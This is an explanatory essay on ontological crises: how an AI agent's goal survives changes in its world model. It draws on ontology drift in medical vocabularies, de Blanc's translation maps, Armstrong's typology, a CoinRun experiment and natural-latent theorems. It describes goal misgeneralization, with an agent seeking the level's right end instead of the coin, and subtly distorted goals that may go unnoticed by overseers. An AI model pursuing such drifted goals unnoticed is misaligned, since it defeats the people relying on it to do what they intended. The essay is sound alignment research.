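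Gene records change little from month to month but considerably over a few years. *How Stable is Your Ontology?* (Durusau, 2013) quotes a study in which Jesse Gillis and Paul Pavlidis compared the concepts assigned to each gene in different releases. From one monthly release to the next, a gene's new description was no longer the closest match to its old one for only 3% of genes, but after two years the figure was 20%. Errors can also enter before anyone consults the ontology. *From SNPs to Pathways* describes an analysis of 204 genetic variants linked to colorectal cancer, which software first had to assign to genes. Every combination of software and gene catalog identified the TGF-beta signaling pathway, but only some identified the cadherin signaling pathway.

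None of these researchers was writing about agents, but the difference between new records and revised concepts matters for an agent. In the formula for expected utility, new evidence changes the probabilities P(*s* | *a*), while a revised concept can change what *U* counts. When the influenza result changed in 2012, biologists had learned more about which genes respond to interferon-gamma, but the concept presumably still meant what it had in 2008. An agent that changed its plans for this reason would be pursuing the same goal with better information. Low agreement between releases is therefore weak evidence that a goal has lost its meaning, because much of the disagreement may come from learning.

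This defense doesn't work if the agent's goal depends on the set of known cases. If the goal is to act on the genes currently filed under a concept, a new record changes the goal as well as the evidence.

### When one missing link matters

Changes to the ontology alone can still badly distort the answer to a particular question. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the records of about 7 million American patients to calculate how individual errors in SNOMED CT would affect searches for patients. The errors were 407 missing "is a" links and 48 wrong ones, as judged by experts.

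One missing link was between "osteoarthritis of knee" and "arthritis of knee". Without it, a search for arthritis of the knee found only 47,552 of the 660,907 patients it would otherwise have found, a recall of 7%. A wrong link could be just as bad. SNOMED CT had placed "finding of thought content", which covers any observation about what a patient is thinking, below "disturbance in content of thought". A search for the disturbance found 212,681 patients, but would have found only 8 without that link.

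The researchers also measured each error's overall effect by averaging recall over the concept directly above the missing link and all of that concept's ancestors. For knee arthritis, the average was 0.87, or 0.97 when they pooled the patient counts, which gives larger categories more weight. Both numbers are high because a very general search, such as one for all disorders, finds most of the missing patients through other codes. They are useful to an editor deciding which errors to fix first, but they would badly mislead a doctor who only wants to find patients with knee arthritis.

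Many of the errors did little harm. A missing link below "traumatic blister" hid only 77 of 29,885 patients. Hao and colleagues report that missing links significantly reduced recall, but the test adds little because a missing link can never increase recall. The study also doesn't establish how common serious errors are, since it started from errors that people had already found. There are probably many more errors. The same group had earlier found 3,228 possible missing links, and an expert who checked 100 of them confirmed 89.

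### Why an agent may be less forgiving

Exact-match tests overstate how much an ontology change harms a biologist's conclusions, because a biologist can recognize a familiar process under a different concept. An agent whose utility function refers to one identifier can't do this unless someone has built in a way to give credit for related concepts.

Such credit can also be misplaced. Apoptosis is a form of cell suicide, and in the Gene Ontology, "positive regulation of apoptotic process" and "negative regulation of apoptotic process" have the same parent. A measure based on distance in the hierarchy therefore scores them as similar. That is reasonable for a biologist who wants to know what an experiment was about. But an agent looking for a cancer drug wants the tumor's cells to die, so the first concept describes success and the second describes the opposite.

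Average error can also mislead, because it describes a typical option and an agent looks for the best one. For example, an agent might have to choose among 100 health programs, of which 99 would each prevent 50 cases of a disease and the last would prevent none. After an update to its world model, the agent still scores the 99 correctly, but a misplaced concept makes it estimate that the last would prevent 60 cases. The agent will then always pick the useless program, even though its average error is only 0.6 cases per program and a random choice would have a 99% chance of preventing 50 cases.

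The missing knee link could have this effect. It hides 93% of patients, all of whom have osteoarthritis, the most common type of knee arthritis. The patients who remain have other or unspecified types, so an agent comparing treatments for knee arthritis would undervalue treatments for osteoarthritis. If the hidden patients were a random 93%, the agent might still rank the treatments correctly.

Jacobson and colleagues similarly advise algorithm developers to be cautious about using the Gene Ontology as an "optimization target". They also say that biologists should treat enrichment analysis as exploratory and never as a primary finding. A biologist who follows this advice runs another experiment before relying on the result, and that experiment may reveal mistakes in the ontology. This check is missing when an agent acts directly on its scores.

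Clarke and colleagues' method suggests a check an agent could run before acting on a new world model. The agent would work out its decision four times, once for each combination of old or new concepts with old or new evidence. If only the new evidence changes the decision, the agent has probably just learned something. If the new concepts change it while the evidence stays the same, a person should look at the revision before the agent acts. Because the check compares decisions, it ignores the many revisions that don't change what the agent does. But the agent must be able to describe the same evidence in both sets of concepts, which is easy when editors have moved one concept and much harder when the new model has no atoms in it.

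## Can an agent work out the translation by itself?

An agent whose new world model has no atoms can still compare the new model with the old one. De Blanc proposes that the agent match the states of the two models so that they behave as similarly as possible, then use the match to evaluate its old goal. The agent can do this without being told what any of the states mean.

### Matching two models by their behavior

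His method applies to models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on the current state. A model is a set of probability tables. Each action *x* has a transition matrix *T*ˣ, in which each column gives the chances of reaching each state from one starting state. An output matrix *A* gives the chances of each reading in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one.

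The translation map φ takes a state of the new model and returns a probability for each state of the old one. The new utility of a state *s* is the average old utility of the states it might correspond to:

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) · *U*₀(*t*),

where the sum runs over the old states *t*.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labeled. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to an exact match. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

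To make this something a computer can search for, he adds a map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent translates the current state into the old model with φ, applies the action there, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. This means φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ, and the same should work in the other direction. The models should also predict similar sensor readings after translation.

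He measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ),

which measures how badly the probabilities *q* predict outcomes that really follow *p*. It is zero if the two are the same and infinite if *q* rules out something that *p* allows. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize

Σ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹),

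where both sums run over the actions. (The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each of the terms with *A*, so the matrices don't fit together. This version follows his description in words.)

### Four cells become five

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end or, less plausibly, stop one cell short of it, because the corridor is one cell longer than it thought.

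His program started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. Different runs ended at several different answers. The table shows φ from the best of ten runs.

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The original goal survives intact, since only new cell 5 gets any utility.

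The ends are easy to match because each has its own sensor reading. The cells between them match much less well because they look alike, and the agent can tell them apart only by counting steps. Moving right from new cell 2 leads to new cell 3, but simulating the move through the old model gives new cell 3 a probability of only 28% and new cell 4 a probability of 72%. When new cell 3 is translated into the old model and back, it comes back as itself with a probability of only 27.6% and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbors, although De Blanc observes that translating a state this way nearly recovers it.

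The same map can translate goals that de Blanc doesn't discuss.

| Goal | Utilities of the four old cells | Utilities of the five new cells |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in the second cell | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |
| Stand anywhere between the ends | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0 |
| Stand as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 |

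The last two goals survive translation well. One reader of the paper worried that a translated goal could rise in steps instead of smoothly. If an agent that wants to go as far right as possible learns that there are 100 positions where it had seen 10, it may have no reason to move from position 90 to position 99, because both translate to the same old position. This doesn't happen in the corridor, because φ treats new cell 3 as a mixture, so every step to the right still helps.

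"Stand in the second cell" does worse, because the goal now spreads over two cells. An agent with nothing else to consider will still go to new cell 2, which has the highest utility. But if each step subtracts 0.6 points, an agent in new cell 3 will stay there, because staying gives it 0.503 points and moving to new cell 2 gives it 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Under the old goal, a step from the third cell to the second was well worth taking.

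φ describes only which old cell new cell 3 behaves like, so 0.503 is not the probability that the people who set the goal would have wanted new cell 3. Suppose they chose the second cell because it had a power socket. If the socket is one step from the left end, it is in new cell 2, and if it is two steps from the right end, it is in new cell 3. An agent that thought these equally likely should give each cell 0.5, instead of giving 1 to new cell 2 and 0.503 to new cell 3.

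SNOMED CT's curators would probably retire "second cell" as outdated, add "possibly replaced by" links to new cells 2 and 3, and leave the choice to someone who knew what the cell was for. This comparison is an inference. De Blanc's method has the advantage of letting the agent act at once, but it settles the choice with a number that has nothing to do with sockets, and someone who saw only the agent's behavior wouldn't know that the replacement had been uncertain.

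### What the method can't do

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he means it to start work on the problem, not finish it. He concedes that the method is intractable for large models. The two maps for the corridor need only 40 numbers, but a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, that time steps stay the same length, and that nothing in the model is continuous.

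In practice, he would have programmers write the goal for one model they understand and translate it into a family of other models before they switch the agent on. The agent would start with a complete utility function. This works only if the family includes whatever model the agent later needs, and a programmer who knew only classical physics would have had trouble including quantum physics.

In a 2011 LessWrong discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader objected that it was premature to look for specific algorithms when choosing a world model raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another questioned his use of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first.

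The order he chose makes sense because reversing it would make the total infinite for every map in the corridor example, so the agent couldn't tell a good map from a bad one. Each action there has only one possible result, and no translation through four cells can reproduce every move in five. Adding up all the columns with equal weight is harder to justify, because the agent may end up with a map that is accurate for states that don't matter to its goal and poor for the one state its goal depends on.

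Machine-learning researchers have since developed related methods. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) describes a typical requirement for translating a detailed causal model into a coarser one: the result should be the same whether one intervenes before or after translating. *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (2026) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how well such translations fit across a network of models. Finding translations among *N* models can involve up to *N*(*N* − 1)/2 separate learning problems.

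*Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (2020) matches environments by how they respond to actions, including pairs with different physics. Its program first learns to predict one environment, then learns the translation. If it learned both together, it could map everything to zero, which would eliminate the error but make the translation worthless. De Blanc avoids this because both his models stay fixed during the search, but an agent still revising its new model might not.

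*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (2019) looks for maps that carry the best behavior from one setting to another. But its definition of such a map depends on which actions are best in each setting, and an agent whose goal is undefined in its new model doesn't yet know which actions are best there.

A faster algorithm wouldn't fix the deeper problem that similar behavior is weak evidence of why anyone set the goal. Suppose an agent learned about non-A, non-B hepatitis from transfusion wards, where the illness often became chronic. It then gets a model that includes hepatitis E, which usually passes within weeks, much like hepatitis A. A negative test for hepatitis A would count against matching the two, but if enough of the other predictions fit, φ could still translate hepatitis E mostly as hepatitis A. The agent would then see little value in preventing hepatitis E, even though it is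 neither A nor B.

### Never giving up the old model

A critic on LessWrong argued in 2011 that some agents would never have an ontological crisis. If programmers write an agent's goal and its initial beliefs in terms of the same world model, the agent can't abandon that model. When it sees something unexpected, it either gets more and more confused or finds an explanation in the old terms. Its utility function still applies unchanged, but may no longer match what the programmers intended.

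This seems right about such agents, but it makes the problem harder to see. Suppose the agent in the corridor can only believe that the corridor has four cells, but can give those cells hidden properties. It notices that crossing the corridor takes one more step than it should. It could conclude that the second cell is twice as long as the others, in which case new cells 2 and 3 both count as the second cell. Or it could conclude that the third cell is twice as long, in which case only new cell 2 counts as the second cell. Both explanations predict the same observations. The agent may pick one for no good reason, and its choice then determines where it is willing to stand.

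Another suggestion on the forum is to let the agent predict the world with any model but evaluate the results only in its original concepts. The agent then needs φ to translate its predictions into those concepts.

Abram Demski's *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a looser way to keep an old model. Demski, who works on agent foundations, asks what a learner should take from a simplified model that gets something right but can't be trusted on the details. If a strong learner trains on unlimited answers from a weak model, it eventually copies the weak model's mistakes. An ordinary Bayesian update makes this worse because it treats each answer as certain. Demski would instead have each answer only shift the odds, and would limit the total shift from all the answers.

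Suppose the old model's first answer multiplies the odds of a claim by 2, its second by the square root of 2, its third by the fourth root of 2, and so on. Together, its answers can never multiply the odds by more than 4, however many it gives. They can raise a claim that starts at odds of 1 to 9 to at most 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, so strong evidence from elsewhere can still override the old model.

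Demski considers this progress on ontological crises, but admits that the formal details are rushed and that the idea gives no new reason to hope for generalization to unfamiliar situations. An agent could use the idea to treat a goal like "keep the atoms moving at this speed" as limited evidence of what people want, but somebody would still have to decide how strong that evidence is.

### Armstrong's typology

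In October 2011, Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted an informal typology that ranks what could happen if a method like de Blanc's failed. LessWrong's entry on ontological crises links to it.

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's view of the danger |
|---|---|
| The agent can't understand the world at all | None, but very unlikely |
| Its goal is scrambled, and nothing it does makes a difference to the goal | Low |
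| Its goal is scrambled, but it can still pursue it | Very high, though people may notice |
| Its goal resembles the old one with a lot of noise | Highest, because people may not notice |
| Its goal resembles the old one with a little noise | High, though some safeguards may survive |

These are informal guesses, and commenters disputed several of them. One commenter argued that an agent with very little influence over its goal might gather resources to look for more influence, which wouldn't be harmless. Armstrong answered that he had meant no influence at all.

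The most useful observation is probably that the worst damage to a goal isn't the most dangerous. An agent with a nonsensical goal may behave strangely enough for someone to stop it, whereas the agent that settles for new cell 3 appears to work normally. Concepts that drift while keeping their identifiers cause trouble for a similar reason.

### When a goal has several heirs

Armstrong later treated ontological crises as the extreme case of what he calls model splintering, in which the concepts behind a goal break down as the agent's model or surroundings change. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, his example of an easy case is whether a car in a new color is still a car.

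He points out that an old concept may have one successor or several. The everyday idea behind "It feels hot today" led to the physicist's temperature, which relates energy to entropy, but also to the scientific study of how people feel heat. De Blanc's temperature goal therefore has two possible translations, even if the physics is perfect. An agent that keeps a drafty room at exactly 20 degrees meets the goal in the physicist's sense, but the people inside may feel cold.

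In Armstrong's formal version, an extension of a goal to a new model must agree with the old goal wherever the old one applied. A problem arises when the goal has splintered, meaning that several simple extensions meet this condition but disagree about new situations. He considers only simple extensions because one can always invent a contrived extension that makes an exception for a single object.

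Suppose a ward's old hepatitis files record three facts about each patient. *N* is 1 if tests ruled out hepatitis A and B, *T* is 1 if the patient had a transfusion, and *C* is 1 if the illness became chronic. Every case of non-A, non-B hepatitis in the files has all three, and the other patients have none. The agent could then score a patient as

α*N* + β*T* + γ*C*, with α + β + γ = 1,

and agree with the files whatever the three weights are. But a patient from a water-borne outbreak, who recovers quickly and never had a transfusion, scores α, and the files contain no information about what α should be. Armstrong would have the agent become more cautious at this point, or ask a person.

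Listing the candidates is hard because many features can distinguish the same examples. In the interview, Armstrong describes pictures of two stacked digits, either two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could tell the pictures apart by any curve in either digit. He thinks new pictures can narrow down the candidates even if nobody labels them. For example, a picture of a zero above a one shows that the top and bottom digits can differ. He also admits that his formalism is so general that one can easily construct cases where extending a concept works and others where it fails. He thinks how often it works is mainly a question for experiment.

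### An experiment with a coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *CoinRun*, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to avoid monsters and lava to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same rewards. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

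| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, without any training | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| New agent that pursues both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| New agent after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The standard agent had learned to go right and picked up coins only when they were in its way. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

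The new agent first explored 50 of the changed levels without receiving any rewards. An algorithm compared what it saw there with its training data and produced two candidate goals, which turned out to be reaching the right-hand end of the level and getting the coin. The researchers describe how a person could choose between them by looking at one picture of success for each. The agent then trained in the changed levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

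Some of the improvement may have come from this extra practice, which the standard agent didn't get. But the new agent also turned back for coins it had passed, so it was pursuing a different goal. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues don't explain how it produces its candidates. The change was also mild compared with a real ontological crisis, because coins and walls still existed in the new levels.

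De Blanc's method wouldn't have helped here. The standard agent went wrong by carrying "go to the right end" perfectly into the new levels, just as the agent in the corridor does. It couldn't have learned from the structure of either world that the right end mattered only because of the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues intend later versions of the agent to choose between the candidates without human help. Both candidates fit every reward the agent had received, so it would need other evidence about what its designers wanted.

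## When is a translation guaranteed to exist?

De Blanc's search returns a translation map even when no good one exists. Later researchers have looked for conditions under which a good translation must exist, whatever the new world model is. Their work began with a puzzle about what people's goals refer to.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, imagines an AI that tries to learn his values by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country he seldom hears about. If the pictures don't show it, he ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. If they include a news report about mass graves, he ranks it low, but the AI may conclude only that he prefers genocides to go unreported.

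He cares about the people, not the pictures. Most goals likewise concern things we infer from what we see and hear, such as trees, cars or other people's happiness, and sometimes we never find out whether we were right. Someone can want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily and never learn whether the friend is.

A goal defined over raw observations therefore fails to capture what the person wants, as it did for the agent with the thermometer. But the things people infer belong to their world models, which may be wrong. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. An AI that adopts this person's world model will make bad predictions, but the goal may be undefined in the AI's own, more accurate model. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another world model, correspond to the things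 a person's goals are about, and what "correspond" means here.

Trees are a more hopeful case than ghosts. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice that the same pattern turns up in many places on Earth, and that studying one tree helps predict what others are like.

### Two conditions

Statisticians call a variable "latent" if they infer it rather than observe it. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of a field of tulips and sunflowers where people can measure only each plant's height and flower color. The tall plants are yellow and the short ones are red, so color helps to predict height. Species is a latent variable that explains this correlation. Among the tulips alone, color no longer helps to predict height. Either measurement is enough to identify a plant's species.

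In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved that latent variables with these two properties can always be translated in a certain sense. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. They ask when Λᴬ must be a function of Λᴮ, so that anyone who knows the value of Λᴮ can work out the value of Λᴬ.

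Alice can stand for an agent's old world model and Bob for its new one. If Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, every state of the new model determines the value of the old term used in the agent's goal, so the agent can still evaluate that goal.

The condition of mediation requires *X*₁ and *X*₂ to be independent once the latent variable is known:

P(*X*₁ = *x*₁, *X*₂ = *x*₂ | Λ = λ) = P(*X*₁ = *x*₁ | Λ = λ) · P(*X*₂ = *x*₂ | Λ = λ).

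In other words, Λ fully explains why the two go together. The condition of redundancy requires that each observable alone is enough to recover Λ:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They assume that Λᴬ and Λᴮ both satisfy mediation. If Λᴬ also satisfies redundancy, then it is a function of Λᴮ, whichever latent variable Bob uses.

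### Why the conditions are enough

The exact case has a short proof. Suppose Bob's latent variable has the value λ, and let *p* be the probability that Alice's then has the value *v*. By redundancy, *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) each equal *v* with probability *p*. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given λ, so the probability that both functions equal *v* is *p* × *p*. But the two functions always agree, so this probability is also *p*. Therefore *p*² = *p*, so *p* is either 0 or 1, and Bob's value determines Alice's.

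The proof also shows how to construct the translation. For each value λ, the agent takes any result *x*₁ that is possible when Λᴮ = λ and calculates *f*₁(*x*₁). Every such result gives the same answer, so the agent doesn't need to search through candidate maps as de Blanc's program did.

The guarantee relies only on redundancy for Alice's latent variable and mediation for Bob's. A goal can therefore safely refer to a concept that explains very little, as long as each observable reveals that concept and the new model explains how the observables are related.

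Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions would give the same guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent variable, which satisfies mediation because once *X*₁ is known, *X*₂ adds no information about it. He could also use *X*₂. For a guarantee that covers both choices, Alice's latent variable must be a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition. But redundancy is necessary only if the guarantee must cover every model Bob could have. A concept that fails this condition may still translate well into the one new model that an agent actually adopts.

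### A virus with two traces

In an invented example, half of a clinic's patients carry a virus. One test measures their antibodies, and another looks for the virus's genes and identifies the strain. The table shows the share of patients with each pair of results.

| | No viral genes | Strain 1 | Strain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antibodies | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Low antibodies | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| High antibodies | 0% | 10% | 10% |

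Alice's latent variable is whether the patient is infected. Either test reveals this, so redundancy holds. Among infected patients, 60% have low antibodies, 50% have strain 1, and 30% have both. Since 60% × 50% = 30%, the results are independent in this group, and the same calculation works for the other combinations. Uninfected patients all have the same results, so the results are independent in that group too, and mediation holds.

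Bob's latent variable has three values: uninfected, infected with strain 1, and infected with strain 2. It also satisfies mediation and determines the value of Alice's. If Alice's goal gives 1 point for each infection prevented, the translated goal gives 1 point for each infection prevented, whichever the strain. Mondo's editors do something similar when they add two genetic forms below an existing disease, which leaves every old record true.

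The guarantee doesn't hold in the other direction. Antibody levels don't identify the strain, so a goal about strain 1 alone has no guaranteed translation, and Alice's model has nothing that matches it.

### Two tests that sometimes disagree

Now suppose each test gives only a positive or negative result, and the tests disagree for one patient in ten.

| | Second test positive | Second test negative |
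|---|---|---|
| First test positive | 45% | 5% |
| First test negative | 5% | 45% |

Alice believes that half the patients are infected and that each test is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time. Bob believes that the first test is always right and the second is wrong 10% of the time. Both models predict exactly the percentages in the table, and both satisfy mediation. Redundancy fails in Alice's model because neither test shows for certain whether a patient is infected.

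The two models disagree about patients whose first test is positive and second is negative. Bob is certain that they are infected, while Alice thinks the odds are even. No number of further results from these two tests could show who is right. If an agent meant to treat infected patients switched from Alice's model to Bob's, it would become certain that everyone in this group needed treatment and that nobody with the opposite results did, although it had learned nothing new about either group.

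*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) analyzes the same pattern in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The two test results share 0.531 bits of information. But no variable except a constant can be determined with certainty from each result separately, so the information they share in this stricter sense is zero bits. Any latent variable that fully explains their agreement must carry at least 0.873 bits about them. An exact natural latent exists only when these three quantities are equal.

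A little noise barely reduces the information two readings share, but it can eliminate the part that both reveal with certainty. If two yes-or-no readings always match, they share one bit, and each reveals all of it. If a random coin toss replaces one reading 1% of the time, they still share 0.955 bits, but the amount that both reveal with certainty falls to zero. Since real laboratory tests always have some errors, the exact theorem almost never applies to them.

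### How much error the guarantee allows

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also has an approximate version. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂ bits, then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂,

where H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent variable that remains once Bob's is known.

Their example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the first. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's winner. Tracking the errors separately for the two batches lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

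These averages hide a big difference between coins. The winner is practically certain for most coins, but close to random for the roughly 6% that are nearly fair. A goal that mattered mainly for nearly fair coins would gain little from the guarantee, even though its average error would look excellent.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how small the errors can be for two measurements that follow a joint bell curve. Suppose a latent variable fully explains the correlation ρ between them. Then a person who has seen one measurement could still learn something about the latent variable from the other. If this amount is the same for both measurements, it is at least

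½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits.

It is 0.42 bits when the correlation is 0.8. It rises toward half a bit as the measurements become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical.

The same half a bit appears when Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, a gain of about half a bit however many rolls she started with. After a million rolls, this gain matters little because her estimate was already very precise. Half a bit of uncertainty about a yes-or-no concept would matter much more, because it means being only about 89% sure of the answer.

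A latent variable that explains slightly less can be much easier to share. At a correlation of 0.8, leaving about 7% of the shared information unexplained cuts the minimum from 0.42 to about 0.26 bits. So a somewhat cruder concept may be a better choice for a goal that has to stay defined when the model changes.

Some versions of the theory, including the one behind these calculations, allow a latent variable to include its own random noise. This makes natural latents easier to detect in data, but Bob can't be expected to know Alice's private noise. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a noise-free one exists with a similar error. Their first proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step that they couldn't repair, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

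### Viruses and diagnoses by exclusion

None of this work is about medical vocabularies, so applying it to them is an inference. A virus that leaves several independent traces is a good candidate for a stable concept. Hepatitis C, for example, leaves genetic material in the blood and provokes antibodies, and laboratories can test for either. Even if biologists later divide it into strains or revise their account of how it damages the liver, any model that explains why the two test results are correlated should still contain the infection in some form.

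Even here, the choice of concept matters. Some people clear the virus without treatment but keep their antibodies, so the antibody test shows whether someone has ever had the infection, while the genetic test shows whether they have it now. A goal that mentions only "hepatitis C" could mean either, and neither meaning is fully redundant across the two tests.

"Non-A, non-B hepatitis" does much worse. Redundancy fails, because a doctor couldn't make the diagnosis from any one finding alone.

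Mediation fails as well. In an invented example, half the patients with this diagnosis have hepatitis C and half have hepatitis E. Among those with hepatitis C, 80% had a transfusion and 70% become chronically ill, and having a transfusion is unrelated to becoming chronically ill. Among those with hepatitis E, 10% had a transfusion and none become chronically ill. Then 62% of all the patients who had a transfusion become chronically ill, compared with 13% of the rest. Explaining this difference requires knowing which virus the patients have, not just their diagnosis.

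An unexplained pattern like this suggests that a better model will split the concept, as happened here. An agent could look for such patterns among its own concepts before anyone discovered the cause, much as Smith proposed to find suspect entries by comparing the cases filed under them. It would get some false alarms, because differences in patients' ages, for example, could produce a similar pattern within a single disease.

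### Many concepts at once

Medical concepts form hierarchies, but the theorem covers one latent variable at a time. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers whole systems of latent variables. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of his results.

The summary's example is a set of 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. A good model has a latent variable for the center of each cluster, another for the center of each group, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. Condensation scores a model by comparing the information in each subset of the points with the information in all the latent variables that influence that subset. A model with only one latent variable, which influences every point, scores badly on small subsets because that variable contains far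 more information than the few points do.

If two agents' models both score perfectly, each concept in one model is equivalent to its counterpart in the other, provided we count the more general concepts above it as part of the concept. By analogy, two medical ontologies might agree about hepatitis C only when we also consider what each records about viral hepatitis and infection in general. That would fit the curators' experience that editing a concept's ancestors can change the concept for practical purposes.

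Perfect scores are even harder to get than exact natural latents, because a single observation has to reveal every latent variable above it. One patient's file rarely reveals everything about a disease, let alone about infections in general. The theorem also has a version for imperfect scores, but it has to allow for information leaked into neighboring concepts.

### If the predictions change

In the theorem, Alice and Bob make the same predictions, whereas a scientific revision usually changes predictions. This is probably the most important objection to applying the theorem to ontological crises.

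According to Wentworth and Lorell, the agents need to agree only about *X*₁ and *X*₂. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are approximately independent. A new theory that predicts those chunks correctly and explains how they are related must therefore include the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this test to check which current concepts are likely to survive in future theories.

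This offers some hope for de Blanc's agent. If it had first looked for natural latents in its classical model, it could have rewritten its goal in terms of temperature instead of atoms. But quantum physics changes the detailed predictions for a gas, so the agent would have to describe the chunks in a way that both theories could predict equally well.

Nearly equal predictions don't always guarantee a translation. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a communication line that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output matches the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc also used, which is small compared with the million bits sent. Yet the first agent's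 natural latent is the entire message, while the second agent's is empty.

The agents can partly repair this by constructing their latent variables with a standard method, which resamples each part of the data given the rest. In this example, they would then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. A similar limit on disagreement applies in general, but it gets weaker as the number of variables grows.

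One commenter questioned whether the original result is a flaw, since a short paper about a decisive experiment can lead researchers to abandon one theory of the brain for another, and their concepts ought to change with it. This seems right, because if nothing connects the old concepts to the new ones, a good translation should be empty. But then the guarantee helps least in the most serious crises.

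An agent's own actions can change the predictions too. In the clinic with two tests, an agent that tampers with the antibody test will produce pairs of results that never occurred before, so the theorem no longer applies. The same commenter suggested using a measure of distance between models that accounts for interventions, which would better suit an agent with a goal.

### What people value, and where the data came from

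Many things people care about may not be natural latents. *A visual guide to natural latents* contrasts telling tulips from sunflowers with knowing what counted as polite in Victorian society, which an outsider could hardly work out from a few examples. Chronic pain, which researchers found hard to translate between coding systems, may leave no reliable trace apart from the patient's own report.

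One possible reply is that the "observables" don't have to be measurable, since nobody could record the detailed state of a chunk of gas either. A patient's pain might qualify if separate parts of her nervous system each contained enough information about it, which experiments would have to determine. This reply doesn't help with ghosts, or with values that depend on a particular culture. Goals written using only natural latents would have to leave some of these out.

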